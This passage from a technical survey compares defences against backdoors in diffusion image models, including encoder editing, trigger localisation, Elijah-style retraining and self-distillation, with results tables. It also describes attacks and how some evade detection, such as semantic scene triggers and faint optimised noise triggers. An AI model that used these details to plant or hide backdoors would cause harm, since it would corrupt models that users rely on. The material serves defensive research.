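Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, edit the text encoder and leave the U-Net alone. They change the second matrix $W$ in one feed-forward block of the encoder, which they treat as a store of keys and values. When the block processes the last word of the phrase "the President of the United States", for example, the vector reaching $W$ works as a key, and the output holds information about who the president is. The edit replaces the output for one key:

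$$\hat W=W+\frac{\left(v^*-Wk\right)\left(C^{-1}k\right)^T}{\left(C^{-1}k\right)^Tk}$$

The key $k$ is the average vector for the phrase's last token over several prompts that contain the phrase. $C$ is the sum of $kk^T$ over many keys from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$.

Arad and colleagues find $v^*$ with a short optimisation. They look for a vector that can replace the block's output for that token and bring the encoding of the whole phrase close to that of the new text, while keeping it away from those of unrelated captions. This step probably explains why REFACT took about 63 seconds per trigger in Wang and colleagues' measurements, twelve times as long as UCE.

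REFACT's update has the same form as UCE's, with $C$ in place of $A$. UCE users have to list the words to protect, whereas $C$ already summarises a large body of ordinary text. This may be one reason REFACT does so little harm to clean images. It also changes only 0.24% of the model's parameters.

Where the edit happens also matters. Each token's encoding contains information about the tokens before it, and the end-of-text token summarises the whole prompt, so a trigger can reach the U-Net through every token that follows it. UCE changes the output for the trigger's own token after this mixing, so later tokens may still carry the signal. REFACT changes a block partway through the encoder, and the remaining layers pass the corrected vector on to the tokens that follow.

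Arad and colleagues' tests on ordinary facts also show that FID can miss an edit's side effects. For one set of edits, such as making roses blue by default, FID was 12.67 before editing and 12.48 after. But the share of correct images fell from 96% to 79% on prompts for similar things that the edits should not have changed. Edits to a person's facial features sometimes changed the person's identity.

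### What T2IShield found

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 16 triggers, half from Rickrolling and half from VillanDiffusion, and 100 triggered prompts per trigger. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) and the CLIP similarity between the repaired model's images and images from the same prompts without the trigger. The table averages their results for each attack.

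| Attack | ASR before | ASR, UCE | ASR, REFACT | Similarity before | Similarity, UCE | Similarity, REFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99% | 41% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

UCE stopped all the Rickrolling triggers, but the resulting images were no closer to normal than the attacker's. Wang and colleagues suggest that triggers are usually meaningless tokens, which are easier to represent in the text encoder than in cross-attention. That cannot be the whole explanation, because UCE worked on every odd character, as judged by ASR, but failed completely (ASR of 100%) on "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko", two of which are ordinary words.

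The location of the backdoor explains the Rickrolling results better. A Rickrolling encoder replaces the encoding of the user's whole prompt with the encoding of the attacker's prompt, so the user's request is lost before it reaches the matrices that UCE edits. UCE can blank out the attacker's prompt but cannot recover the user's. REFACT instead repairs the encoder, which contains the backdoor.

VillanDiffusion changes the U-Net but not the text encoder. REFACT still works against it because the trigger word no longer produces the encoding that the U-Net learned to respond to. The backdoor stays in the U-Net, though, so combining that U-Net with a fresh copy of the standard text encoder would reactivate it.

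Wang and colleagues summarise REFACT's result as a 99% success rate for triggers that the search has located correctly. Both of their measures use triggered prompts, so they do not show how either edit affects image quality on clean prompts.

### Four attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4

*Backdoor Sentinel* fills that gap. It tests UCE and REFACT against four attacks, with 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts for each:

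- BadT2I with an invisible character, which adds a patch to the image.
- BadT2I with the sentence "I like this photo.", which also adds a patch.
- EvilEdit, which turns "beautiful dog" into a zebra.
- The personalisation attack, which uses "<dog-toy>" to replace a dog with a particular toy.

Both FIDs compare the model's images with those of a clean model. A few hundred images are too few for a reliable FID, which partly explains why even the unrepaired models score between 36 and 55 on clean prompts. Changes in the score are more informative than its absolute value.

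| Attack | Repair | ASR | Clean FID | Trigger FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | None | 100% | 39.27 | 54.41 |
| | UCE | 0.8% | 128.50 | 75.22 |
| | REFACT | 0.5% | 39.39 | 53.12 |
| BadT2I, sentence | None | 100% | 41.19 | 56.29 |
| | UCE | 0.1% | 46.67 | 48.58 |
| | REFACT | 74.5% | 41.18 | 49.51 |
| EvilEdit | None | 46.8% | 36.28 | 134.46 |
| | UCE | 0.6% | 112.40 | 116.13 |
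| | REFACT | 37.3% | 36.76 | 148.31 |
| Personalisation | None | 92.9% | 54.80 | 179.13 |
| | UCE | 91.4% | 73.27 | 159.21 |
| | REFACT | 81.7% | 54.75 | 141.09 |

When the trigger is the invisible character, both methods remove the backdoor, but UCE more than triples clean FID. The formula suggests this could happen because the token has no clear meaning. If its encoding consists mostly of features that all encodings share, it overlaps with every word, and the edit shifts them all. Nobody has measured these overlaps in the backdoored models, so this is only a plausible explanation.

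The sentence trigger reverses the ranking. UCE almost eliminates the backdoor and raises clean FID by only 5.5 points, while REFACT leaves it working three times out of four. *Backdoor Sentinel* concludes that REFACT has trouble with triggers of several tokens. REFACT rewrites what the encoder stores for only the last token of the phrase, so the other words can still signal the trigger to the U-Net. UCE also aligns the last token, but it uses that token's final encoding, which already reflects the whole sentence. If the sentence comes at the start of the prompt, that encoding is the same every time because no other words precede it. The encoding is also unlikely to resemble much in ordinary prompts, which would explain the small loss of quality.

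Against EvilEdit, UCE removes the zebra without restoring the dog, which explains the high trigger FID. Clean FID also rose, even though the clean prompts in this test contained no dogs, so the edit must have damaged images of other things. REFACT avoided that damage, but the attack still succeeded 37% of the time.

Both methods fail against the personalisation attack. UCE lowers the ASR by only 1.5 points and raises clean FID by 18. The attacker fine-tunes the U-Net on a few photographs of the toy, which changes many of the network's layers, so rewriting $W_K$ and $W_V$ for a single token leaves much of the learned association in place. The trigger's encoding also varies with the words before it in the prompt, so the edit fits some prompts better than others.

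The averages don't show these differences. UCE averages an ASR of 23% and a clean FID of 90, and REFACT averages 49% and 43. A defender who picked the better method for each attack would repair both BadT2I models with little loss of image quality, but would not repair the other two models. The defender can choose without knowing which attack was used, because both edits take about a minute or less and can be tried on copies of the model, using the flagged prompt and some clean ones.

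REFACT left an average ASR of 1% in *T2IShield*'s tests and an ASR of 49% in *Backdoor Sentinel*'s, but the two papers used different triggers. *T2IShield*'s were all single characters or single words. *Backdoor Sentinel* used one trigger of that kind, and REFACT brought the ASR for that trigger below 1% as well.

The comparison may underrate UCE. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes how UCE removes the trigger but lists no protected words, and Gandikota and colleagues needed hundreds of them to keep neighbouring styles intact. A long list might have prevented much of the damage to clean images. The table also gives only one result per method, so it doesn't show how ASR and FID change with the strength of the edit. *Backdoor Sentinel* compares UCE and REFACT with its own fine-tuning repair, which left the ASR at 4% or lower on all four attacks.

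### How much better localisation would help

The success of an edit depends on identifying the right words to edit. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NDDL, a method that finds triggers more reliably. It trains a small network on clean prompts to predict how a model's attention, latent image and noise predictions change from one step to the next. The network's predictions are less accurate for prompts that contain a trigger, so those prompts get high anomaly scores. For each word in a prompt, NDDL tries several replacements that carry little meaning, such as fillers, and measures how far the score falls. If the median fall is large enough, it treats the word as part of the trigger.

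Li and colleagues compared NDDL with T2IShield and with NaviT2I, which looks for tokens that cause unusually large changes in the model's early activations. The table shows the share of triggered prompts in which each method identified every trigger token on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
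| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

Sentence triggers are the hardest for all three methods, perhaps because the backdoor often still works after one word of the sentence has changed. NDDL also improves most over NaviT2I on these triggers, which is useful because UCE handled the sentence trigger well in *Backdoor Sentinel*'s test. A defender with several flagged prompts for the same model can compare the results and keep only the words that recur, so an error on one prompt in ten doesn't have to lead to a wrong edit.

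The measure counts whether a method found all the trigger tokens, but Li and colleagues' definition does not mention ordinary words flagged along with them. Editing those words would damage their meaning to the model for no benefit. NDDL also takes more computation than a binary search. A 20-word prompt with five substitutes per word needs 100 extra runs of the model.

Better localisation would not have prevented the worst results in *Backdoor Sentinel*'s table. In the EvilEdit test, UCE edited exactly the right phrase and still raised clean FID to 112. Li and colleagues tested detection and localisation but did not repair any models, so the benefit of better localisation for a repaired model is unmeasured.

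Localisation starts from a flagged prompt, and how reliably T2IShield flags prompts is also uncertain. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests on BadT2I and EvilEdit, its detectors were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues measured about 85% accuracy on the same two attacks, using a slightly different version of Stable Diffusion and prompts from another collection. Neither difference obviously explains the gap. T2IShield's localisation scores could be just as sensitive to the test conditions.

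### Triggers defined by meaning

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* observes that attackers have been moving from rare characters to natural sentences, which are harder for existing detectors to catch. The attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* goes further. Its trigger is a scene, a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, with no fixed wording. The attacker trains $W_K$ and $W_V$ on 11 paraphrases of the scene, and in the paper's test the backdoor responded to all 100 new paraphrases.

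Every step of the repair is difficult with this attack. The detectors rarely flag its prompts. NaviT2I flagged 12% of them, compared with 10% on a clean model. T2IShield's two detectors flagged 26% and 2%, compared with 11% and 5% on a clean model. The attacker evades detection partly by choosing a target with several objects, which spreads the model's attention. When the target was a single object, T2IShield's detectors caught at least 98% of the prompts.

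Even in a flagged prompt, localisation would probably fail to find the trigger. The attacker also trains the model to behave normally when part of the scene is missing. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, prompts activated the backdoor 7% of the time without the cat, 3% without the butterfly and 18% without the garden. Prompts that lacked two parts never activated it. A binary search would split "a cat chases a butterfly in the garden" into halves that each lack about two parts. Neither half would produce the target, so the search would classify the prompt as a false alarm.

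Replacing one word at a time should work better at first, since changing any key word usually stops the backdoor. But for the same reason, it would mark "cat", "chases", "butterfly" and "garden" as trigger words. Mapping all four to the empty prompt would ruin them for every user, and a paraphrase with "kitty" and "yard" might still trigger the backdoor.

The defender could instead edit the scene as a whole. A language model could paraphrase the flagged prompt to supply the concepts to change, and fragments such as "a cat in the garden" could go on the protected list. This would mirror how the attacker planted the backdoor. The empty prompt would be the wrong replacement, though, because people have good reason to ask for a cat chasing a butterfly. Since the attacker has overwritten the model's original output for that prompt, the defender would need the correct outputs from a clean copy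 of the model. If the model is otherwise an unmodified public release, copying back $W_K$ and $W_V$ would then be simpler, as it is with EvilEdit.

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests its backdoor against pruning and fine-tuning but not against edits such as UCE. The way the search and the formula work suggests that such edits would fail.

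## Retraining the model to ignore the trigger

Model editing changes what a word means to the model, so it does not help when the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. The owner can still prune the model or train it further. The simplest further training is to fine-tune on clean images in the hope that the backdoor fades. An and colleagues tested this in the paper introducing their retraining method, Elijah (released in 2023 and presented at AAAI in 2024). They fine-tuned three BadDiffusion models, each with a different trigger-target pair, on 10% of the clean training data. The ASR stayed close to 100% throughout. With Elijah's additional loss terms, it fell to zero within five epochs.

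### Why clean images leave the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss on the training data. A backdoored model already does well on clean images, so the gradient of the loss on those images is small from the start. Clean images also barely activate the backdoor.

Suppose a trigger adds 1 to every value in a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. With three colours per pixel, the patch has 588 values, so the trigger shifts the noise by a distance of $\sqrt{588}$, or about 24. Clean noise has a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, so a clean sample would have to be about 24 standard deviations from the average to look like a triggered one. If part of the network responds only to noise that far out, its output is zero for every clean example. Its weights then get no gradient, and fine-tuning on clean data leaves them as the attacker set them.

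Retraining has to include triggered noise, but the defender does not know the trigger. Elijah first reconstructs a trigger, then trains the model to treat noise containing it as clean noise.

### Searching for a pattern that shifts the output

The search uses the distribution shift that noise backdoors have in common. With $\mu_c^t$ as the average clean input at timestep $t$ and $\mu_b^t$ as the average triggered one, An and colleagues write this shift as a multiple of the trigger $\tau$:

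$$\mu_b^t-\mu_c^t=\lambda^t\tau$$

Each denoising step has to turn a shift of $\lambda^t\tau$ into a shift of $\lambda^{t-1}\tau$. The search is for a pattern with this property.

Checking every timestep would be slow, because the defender would have to generate the intermediate inputs one after another. At the last timestep $T$, where generation starts, no such work is necessary. Clean inputs there are plain noise with an average of zero, and triggered inputs have an average of $\tau$. The network's average prediction on clean noise is also zero, so the search only has to minimise

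$$\left\|\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\ \right\|$$

An and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gave the best detection when they tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models. The search starts from a random pattern and needs no images. It takes 100 updates on standard and score-based models, and 10 on latent models and those with fast samplers.

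Elijah then adds the pattern to 16 samples of noise, generates an image from each and calculates the average distance between pairs of images. It also measures how noisy the images are. In an example from An and colleagues, the average distance was 0.0001 for a backdoored model and 0.4757 for a clean one. A small classifier, trained on models whose status is known, uses the distance and the noise level to predict whether the model has a backdoor.

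### Three loss terms

The obvious way to cancel the trigger is to make the model's responses to triggered and clean noise equal, by minimising $\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)-\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon,T)\|$. But the model can also achieve this by giving clean noise the backdoored response. An and colleagues therefore freeze a copy of the suspect model, $\epsilon_f$, and use it only on clean noise, as Diff-Cleanse later did with the unpruned model. The first loss term pulls the response to triggered noise towards the copy's response to clean noise:

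$$L_{\text{trigger}}=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon,T)\right\|$$

The second term keeps the response to clean noise where it was:

$$L_{\text{clean}}=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon,T)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon,T)\right\|$$

The third is the ordinary training loss $L$ on clean images. Elijah minimises the sum of all three.

An idealised case shows what each of the first two terms prevents. Assume the backdoored model predicts $\epsilon$ for clean noise and $\epsilon+0.5\tau$ for triggered noise. The table gives the losses, in units of $\|\tau\|$, for four possible results of training.

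| Result of training | Loss without the frozen copy | $L_{\text{trigger}}$ | $L_{\text{clean}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clean noise also gets the backdoored response | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every prediction moves by $-0.5\tau$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Triggered noise gets the clean response | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the loss without the frozen copy is zero even though the backdoor has spread to clean noise. In the third row, the model has cancelled the trigger by shifting all its predictions, which would spoil ordinary images. Training with $L_{\text{trigger}}$ alone would allow that result, but $L_{\text{clean}}$ penalizes it. Only the intended repair brings both terms to zero.

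Both terms apply only to the last timestep. In BadDiffusion's scheme, that step removes about 1% of the trigger from the noise, so correcting it alone would change little. The correction has to carry over to the following steps, which is plausible because the network uses the same weights at every timestep.

### A dead trigger can leave a live backdoor

An and colleagues used only $L_{\text{trigger}}$ and $L_{\text{clean}}$ in the experiment where the attacker's trigger stopped working after 20 updates but a new search found another trigger that worked.

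The two terms correct the model's response to one pattern, so the model can satisfy them by learning an exception for noise near that pattern, and other patterns can still activate the backdoor. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) found that in nearly half of its test cases, a reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor more reliably than the attacker's own.

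Training for longer might extend the correction to these other patterns, but An and colleagues warn that many more updates could substantially reduce clean quality. $L_{\text{clean}}$ protects the response to pure noise at one timestep and leaves the other 999 unprotected, where the network turns half-formed images into finished ones.

The ordinary loss $L$ covers all timesteps and uses real image content, so the repair can run longer without ruining the model. The fine-tuning experiment showed that $L$ cannot remove the backdoor by itself. The published ablations test $L$ alone and the other two terms without $L$, so they do not show how much $L_{\text{clean}}$ contributes when $L$ is present.

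A defender can check a repair by running the search again on the repaired model, and repeat the repair if another trigger turns up.

### Results on 296 backdoored models

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The table shows the relative changes after repair, with SSIM measured against the attacker's target.

| Attack | Model | Change in ASR | Change in SSIM | Change in FID |
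|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion | CelebA-HQ faces | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| TrojDiff | CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| TrojDiff | CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10, score-based model | −0.96 | −0.90 | 0.17 |
| VillanDiffusion | CelebA-HQ, latent model | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.31 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10, fast samplers | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.17 |
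| Average | | −0.99 | −0.97 | 0.03 |

Retraining removed the backdoor from every model except the score-based ones, where about 4% of the attacker's successes remained. The loss of clean image quality varied much more between models, and the average loss would have been higher than 0.03 if the latent models had not improved.

An and colleagues attribute the larger rises to the size of the face models and to the sensitivity of the score-based and fast-sampler models to training on small datasets. If they are right, much of the loss of image quality comes from fine-tuning on too few images, and a defender with more clean data would lose less. The loss also depends on the sampler. For VillanDiffusion on CIFAR-10, the rise was 0.14 or 0.15 with nine fast samplers and 0.25 with the other two, PNDM and Heun.

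The size of the trigger and the share of poisoned data made little difference to removal. Elijah eliminated TrojDiff backdoors triggered by white squares from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels, and FID rose by between 0.02 and 0.11, with no steady trend as the squares grew. It also eliminated BadDiffusion backdoors whether the attacker had poisoned 5% or 90% of the data. It removed backdoors from models that fill in missing parts of a picture too, and left that ability almost intact.

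An and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows it. They tried to train backdoors that would survive the repair, once by adding Elijah's removal loss to the attacker's own loss and once by leaving the last timestep clean. Neither attempt produced a working backdoor. Later attacks instead hid the trigger from the search.

### Replacing real images with the model's own

The suspect model can generate the clean images for the ordinary loss. An and colleagues compared repairs that used 10% of the real data with repairs that used the same number of generated images, on three BadDiffusion models. The ASR and SSIM curves overlapped, and the FID curves were similar. Elijah's trigger search needs only noise, so with generated images the method uses no real data.

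Fine-tuning on images the model generated works as long as the model behaves normally on clean noise. Generated images carry over the model's faults, such as missing subjects or repeated poses, and fine-tuning on them can reinforce those faults. If the attack sometimes makes the model produce the target without a trigger, the target would also end up in the training set. All three comparisons used one attack with a fixed-image target, so they do not test these cases. They also do not cover the models that An and colleagues describe as sensitive to small datasets, for which the choice of images should matter most.

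### Later tests of the trigger search

*TERD*, Truong and Le's paper and *Diff-Cleanse* test how well Elijah finds triggers and detects backdoors. None of them runs Elijah's repair step, so An and colleagues' figures are still the main evidence on how well it removes backdoors and how this affects FID.

Jiang and colleagues ran Elijah's search on their own backdoored models and counted how often the reconstructed trigger produced the target. The table shows their results beside the change in ASR that An and colleagues report after repair. The two groups tested different models of the same kinds.

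| Attack | Model | Reconstructed trigger works | Change in ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | CIFAR-10 | 56% | −1.00 |
| BadDiffusion | CelebA-HQ faces | 100% | −1.00 |
| TrojDiff, fixed-image target | CIFAR-10 | 100% | −1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10, fast samplers | 9% | −1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10, score-based model | 12% | −0.96 |
| VillanDiffusion | CelebA-HQ, latent model | 0% | −1.00 |

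On VillanDiffusion models, the search almost never found a pattern that activated the backdoor, yet An and colleagues removed nearly all of these backdoors. The repair may not need a working trigger. The search and the repair both concern the first generation step, while a trigger has to steer the whole process to produce the target. A pattern could therefore resemble the real trigger at the first step and be good enough for $L_{\text{trigger}}$, even if it fails later on. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that weak reconstructions were enough for pruning. Alternatively, the search may have worked better on An and colleagues' models. Running Elijah's repair on Jiang and colleagues' models would show which explanation is right.

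Jiang and colleagues also state that Elijah handles only fixed-image targets, and *TERD* makes the same objection. If the target is a class, such as horses, triggered images differ from one another, and a detector that looks for near-identical images can miss the backdoor. Truong and Le tested a similar check on models with three targets each and caught only 52% of the backdoored ones, while a check on the reconstructed trigger caught 97%. This weakness is in Elijah's detector. The three loss terms in its repair don't refer to the target, so the repair might still work on such models if the defender had a good reconstruction of the trigger.

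### Is half the trigger the right shift?

*TERD* criticises the search for assuming that the output always shifts by half the trigger. It describes 0.5 as a compromise between TrojDiff, for which its analysis gives a multiple of 0, and BadDiffusion, for which it gives 1. The second figure doesn't fit the usual noise schedule. For BadDiffusion the multiple is

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

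and at the last timestep, where $\alpha_t$ is 0.98, this is 0.50. It would approach 1 only if $\alpha_t$ were close to zero. Truong and Le derive the same formula, and they credit Elijah's successes to the fact that 0.5 is about right for the first step.

The criticism is stronger for the other attacks, because the attacker chooses how the trigger enters the noising process and the defender cannot look the multiple up. *TERD* avoids the problem by comparing two noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, that carry the same candidate trigger $r$:

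$$\left\|\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_1,r),t)-\epsilon_1\right]-\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_2,r),t)-\epsilon_2\right]\right\|$$

Each bracket contains the same unknown multiple of the trigger, so that multiple cancels. A blank pattern would also make this expression small, so *TERD* adds a term that favours larger patterns. Elijah's search also has a blank solution but no such term, so its result depends on the random pattern it starts from.

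On CIFAR-10 models, *TERD*'s reconstructions were closer to the real triggers than Elijah's. Their distance from the trigger was 20.7 for BadDiffusion, 4.3 for TrojDiff and 30.0 for VillanDiffusion, compared with 32.9, 22.6 and 43.0 for Elijah. The defender can use the reconstructed trigger to screen starting noise by checking whether each sample is more probable under the clean distribution or the triggered one. In *TERD*'s tests, this sorted every sample correctly. Screening does not change the weights, so it does not reduce clean image quality, but it protects only a service that controls its own inputs.

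### Using more than the first step

Truong and Le trace Elijah's failures to its use of a single timestep. Their method, PureDiffusion, applies the shift equation to the first 50 generation steps, with a separate $\lambda_t$ for each. By the formula above, $\lambda_t$ falls to 0.48 halfway through generation and to 0.16 by timestep 100, so most of the information about the trigger is in the early steps. PureDiffusion then refines the pattern by requiring that different noise samples with the same trigger move towards the same image. The search takes about 40 seconds on one GPU.

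The tests covered eight pairings of trigger and target that are hard to reconstruct, including large stop signs and warning signs. On standard diffusion models, Elijah's reconstructed triggers activated the backdoor 56% of the time on average, ranging from 0 to 95% across pairings. PureDiffusion's averaged 89% and *TERD*'s 36%. *TERD*'s triggers never worked for five of the eight pairings, so its better distances in its own tests did not lead to better triggers here.

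Finding the trigger is separate from repairing the model, so a defender could use the trigger pattern PureDiffusion finds in Elijah's three loss terms. The combination should help most against VillanDiffusion, where Elijah's own reconstructions are weakest. Truong and Le cover only detection, so the combination's effect on ASR and FID is unmeasured.

Truong and Le's detection results for Elijah are far below the 98 to 100% accuracy that An and colleagues reported, and they also disagree with the results in *TERD*. In the table, the 2024 test is from *TERD* and the 2025 test is from Truong and Le, who used the attackers' usual triggers.

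| Attack | Backdoored models flagged, 2024 | Clean models flagged, 2024 | Backdoored models flagged, 2025 | Clean models flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 52% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| TrojDiff | 100% | 100% | 43% | 13% |
| VillanDiffusion | 62% | 97% | 12% | 40% |

In the 2024 test, Elijah flagged every model in the TrojDiff group, including the clean ones. Its classifier learns from example models, so its results depend on which examples it gets, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Backdoored models that pass as clean don't get repaired, while repairing a clean model reduces its image quality somewhat without any benefit.

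### Triggers that resemble clean noise

*TERD* concluded that making the trigger fainter would fail, because the triggered and clean noise would overlap and the model's ordinary images would suffer. Later attacks avoided this problem. In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) tested three defences on CIFAR-10 models with an optimised trigger that is hard to see in the noise. The table gives the share of backdoored models each defence flagged.

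| Defence | VillanDiffusion, visible trigger | Earlier attack with a hidden trigger | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| TERD | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Elijah's reconstruction was at a distance of 41 from TooBad's trigger. The paper's limits on the trigger's size keep its length to at most about 4, so a blank pattern would have been a much closer guess. A repair that trains on such a reconstruction would correct the model's response to noise that the attacker never uses.

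A trigger this small is less protected against ordinary fine-tuning than a large one. At a distance of 4, about 2% of clean noise samples lie closer to the triggered noise than to the centre of the clean noise, measured along the trigger's direction. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore occasionally use the backdoored part of the network, and might weaken it. The same overlap would make a targeted repair more likely to disturb ordinary images. The TooBad results do not show which effect is stronger, because they cover detection and their FID figures describe backdoored models before any repair.

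*BadRSSD* (2026) goes further and states that Elijah can neither detect nor remove its backdoor, because the attack spreads the effect across many layers and timesteps. This is weak evidence about Elijah, since the paper wrongly describes it as a method that finds and prunes neurons. A backdoor with no concentrated group of neurons would be a problem for pruning, but Elijah deletes nothing. A trigger whose shift the search cannot reconstruct would be a problem for Elijah, and *BadRSSD* also reports this for its attack.

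## Fine-tuning guided by a teacher or limited to certain timesteps

Elijah's approach also suits triggers in the prompt, because a backdoored text-to-image model still generates a normal image when the trigger is missing. But text-to-image models are much larger than the unconditional models used in most of Elijah's tests, and they have many more abilities that a repair could damage. In 2025 and 2026, researchers therefore looked for ways to make smaller repairs.

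### Replacing the affected part of the image

Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, correct only the parts of the picture that the trigger changes. They compare the U-Net's intermediate outputs, which they call latents, for prompts with and without the trigger. The average difference shows what the trigger typically does. In a new image, they mark the positions that resemble this difference with a mask $m_p$, and the surrounding area with a wider, blurred mask $m_s$. After smoothing the masks, they mix the triggered latent $h_p$ with the clean latent $h_c$:

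$$h=h_p(1-m_p)(1-m_s)+\alpha\,h_c\,m_p+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\,h_c\,m_s$$

The triggered latent remains where both masks are 0. Elsewhere, the weights do not generally add up to 1. The clean latent has a weight of $1.5\alpha$ where both masks are 1 and $0.5\alpha$ where only the wider mask is 1, so no value of $\alpha$ restores it in both areas. A final blur hides the seams.

Despite the word "unlearning", the paper gives no training loss or rule for changing the weights. Its formula corrects latents while the model generates an image, which would leave the backdoor in the model. It also requires the clean latent, so the defender has to know the trigger and run the prompt without it, which already produces a normal image.

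Jha and colleagues tested the method on a Stable Diffusion v1.4 model with BadT2I's patch backdoor. After the correction, none of about 100 triggered images showed the patch. The CLIP-IQA score rose from 0.6496 to 0.7023. This measure uses CLIP to rate how good a picture looks from 0 to 1, without a reference image or caption. BadT2I's black and white style backdoor affects the whole picture, so the masks had no particular region to select. Jha and colleagues describe the result against this backdoor as partial mitigation and give no figure.

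### The poisoned model as its own teacher

The same team's next method, *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025), does change the weights. It uses knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The backdoored model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a clean prompt, such as "a majestic castle on a hill", and the student receives the same prompt with the trigger added. Training changes only the U-Net, where BadT2I plants its backdoor.

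The loss compares the two noise predictions, $P_t$ for the teacher and $P_s$ for the student, and the cross-attention maps $M^n$, which show where in the picture each of the $N$ tokens acts:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{MSE}(P_t,P_s)+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{MSE}(M_t^n,M_s^n)$$

The teacher has no attention map for the trigger's tokens, because the clean prompt does not contain them. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the picture; a black image, which removes that attention; and the map of a random word inserted in the clean prompt.

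The table shows their results on 100 triggered prompts, plus the figure for Spatial Attention Unlearning. The two papers report identical scores for the unrepaired model and the shared baselines, so the rows are comparable. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report the share of triggered prompts that people judged to have given clean images, so the ASR here is 100% minus that share.

| Repair | Patch: ASR | Patch: CLIP-IQA | Style: ASR | Style: CLIP-IQA |
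|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 0.6496 | not given | 0.7016 |
| Fine-tuning on original images with triggered captions | 3% | 0.6735 | 19% | 0.6374 |
| Spatial Attention Unlearning | 0% | 0.7023 | not given | not given |
| Distillation, predictions only | 3% | 0.6932 | 10% | 0.7046 |
| Distillation, noise as the trigger's map | 0% | 0.6891 | 15% | 0.7135 |
| Distillation, black image as the trigger's map | 2% | 0.7071 | 7% | 0.7162 |
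| Distillation, random word's map | 55% | 0.6677 | 24% | 0.7117 |

Distillation clearly removes most of both backdoors, but the test used too few prompts to rank its better variants. With 100 prompts, an observed ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so the variants that scored 0%, 2% and 3% on the patch could be equally effective. The best map for the patch is also not the best for the style, and a defender would not know in advance which to use.

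The prediction loss is responsible for most of the backdoor removal. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which leaves only the attention loss, the repair did not remove the backdoor. The ASR was 3% at $\alpha=0.3$, zero at 0.5 and 10% at 0.7, on 50 prompts each. The evidence for the attention loss is mainly example images, in which the model trained without it draws a noticeably different scene from the original.

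CLIP-IQA is a poor measure of clean image quality here. If the scores come from triggered prompts, as the ASR does, removing an ugly patch would raise them even if the repair harmed the rest of the model. CLIP-IQA also doesn't take the caption into account, so a good-looking image of the wrong subject scores well. Neither paper reports FID on clean prompts. This matters because the loss, unlike Elijah's, has no term such as $L_{\text{clean}}$ to protect the student's response to clean prompts, so training could change that response without raising the loss.

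Both methods assume that the defender knows the trigger, but distillation may work with part of it. When the trigger was "New Trigger", training with only "New" left an ASR of 1%, and training with only "Trigger" left 5%. A trigger-finding method might therefore need to recover only one word of a short phrase, though this result comes from a single model with a two-word trigger.

The teacher's prompt must also keep its meaning when the trigger is removed. If the trigger is EvilEdit's "beautiful dog" and the whole phrase is removed, the poisoned model would teach the student to generate a scene with no dog.

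Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also tried weighting the attention loss by $t/T$, so that the noisy early steps of generation counted most. Their sample images looked slightly better, but traces of the backdoor remained. The choice of timesteps is central to TNC-Detox, the repair proposed in *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026).

### Finding the timesteps where a backdoor acts

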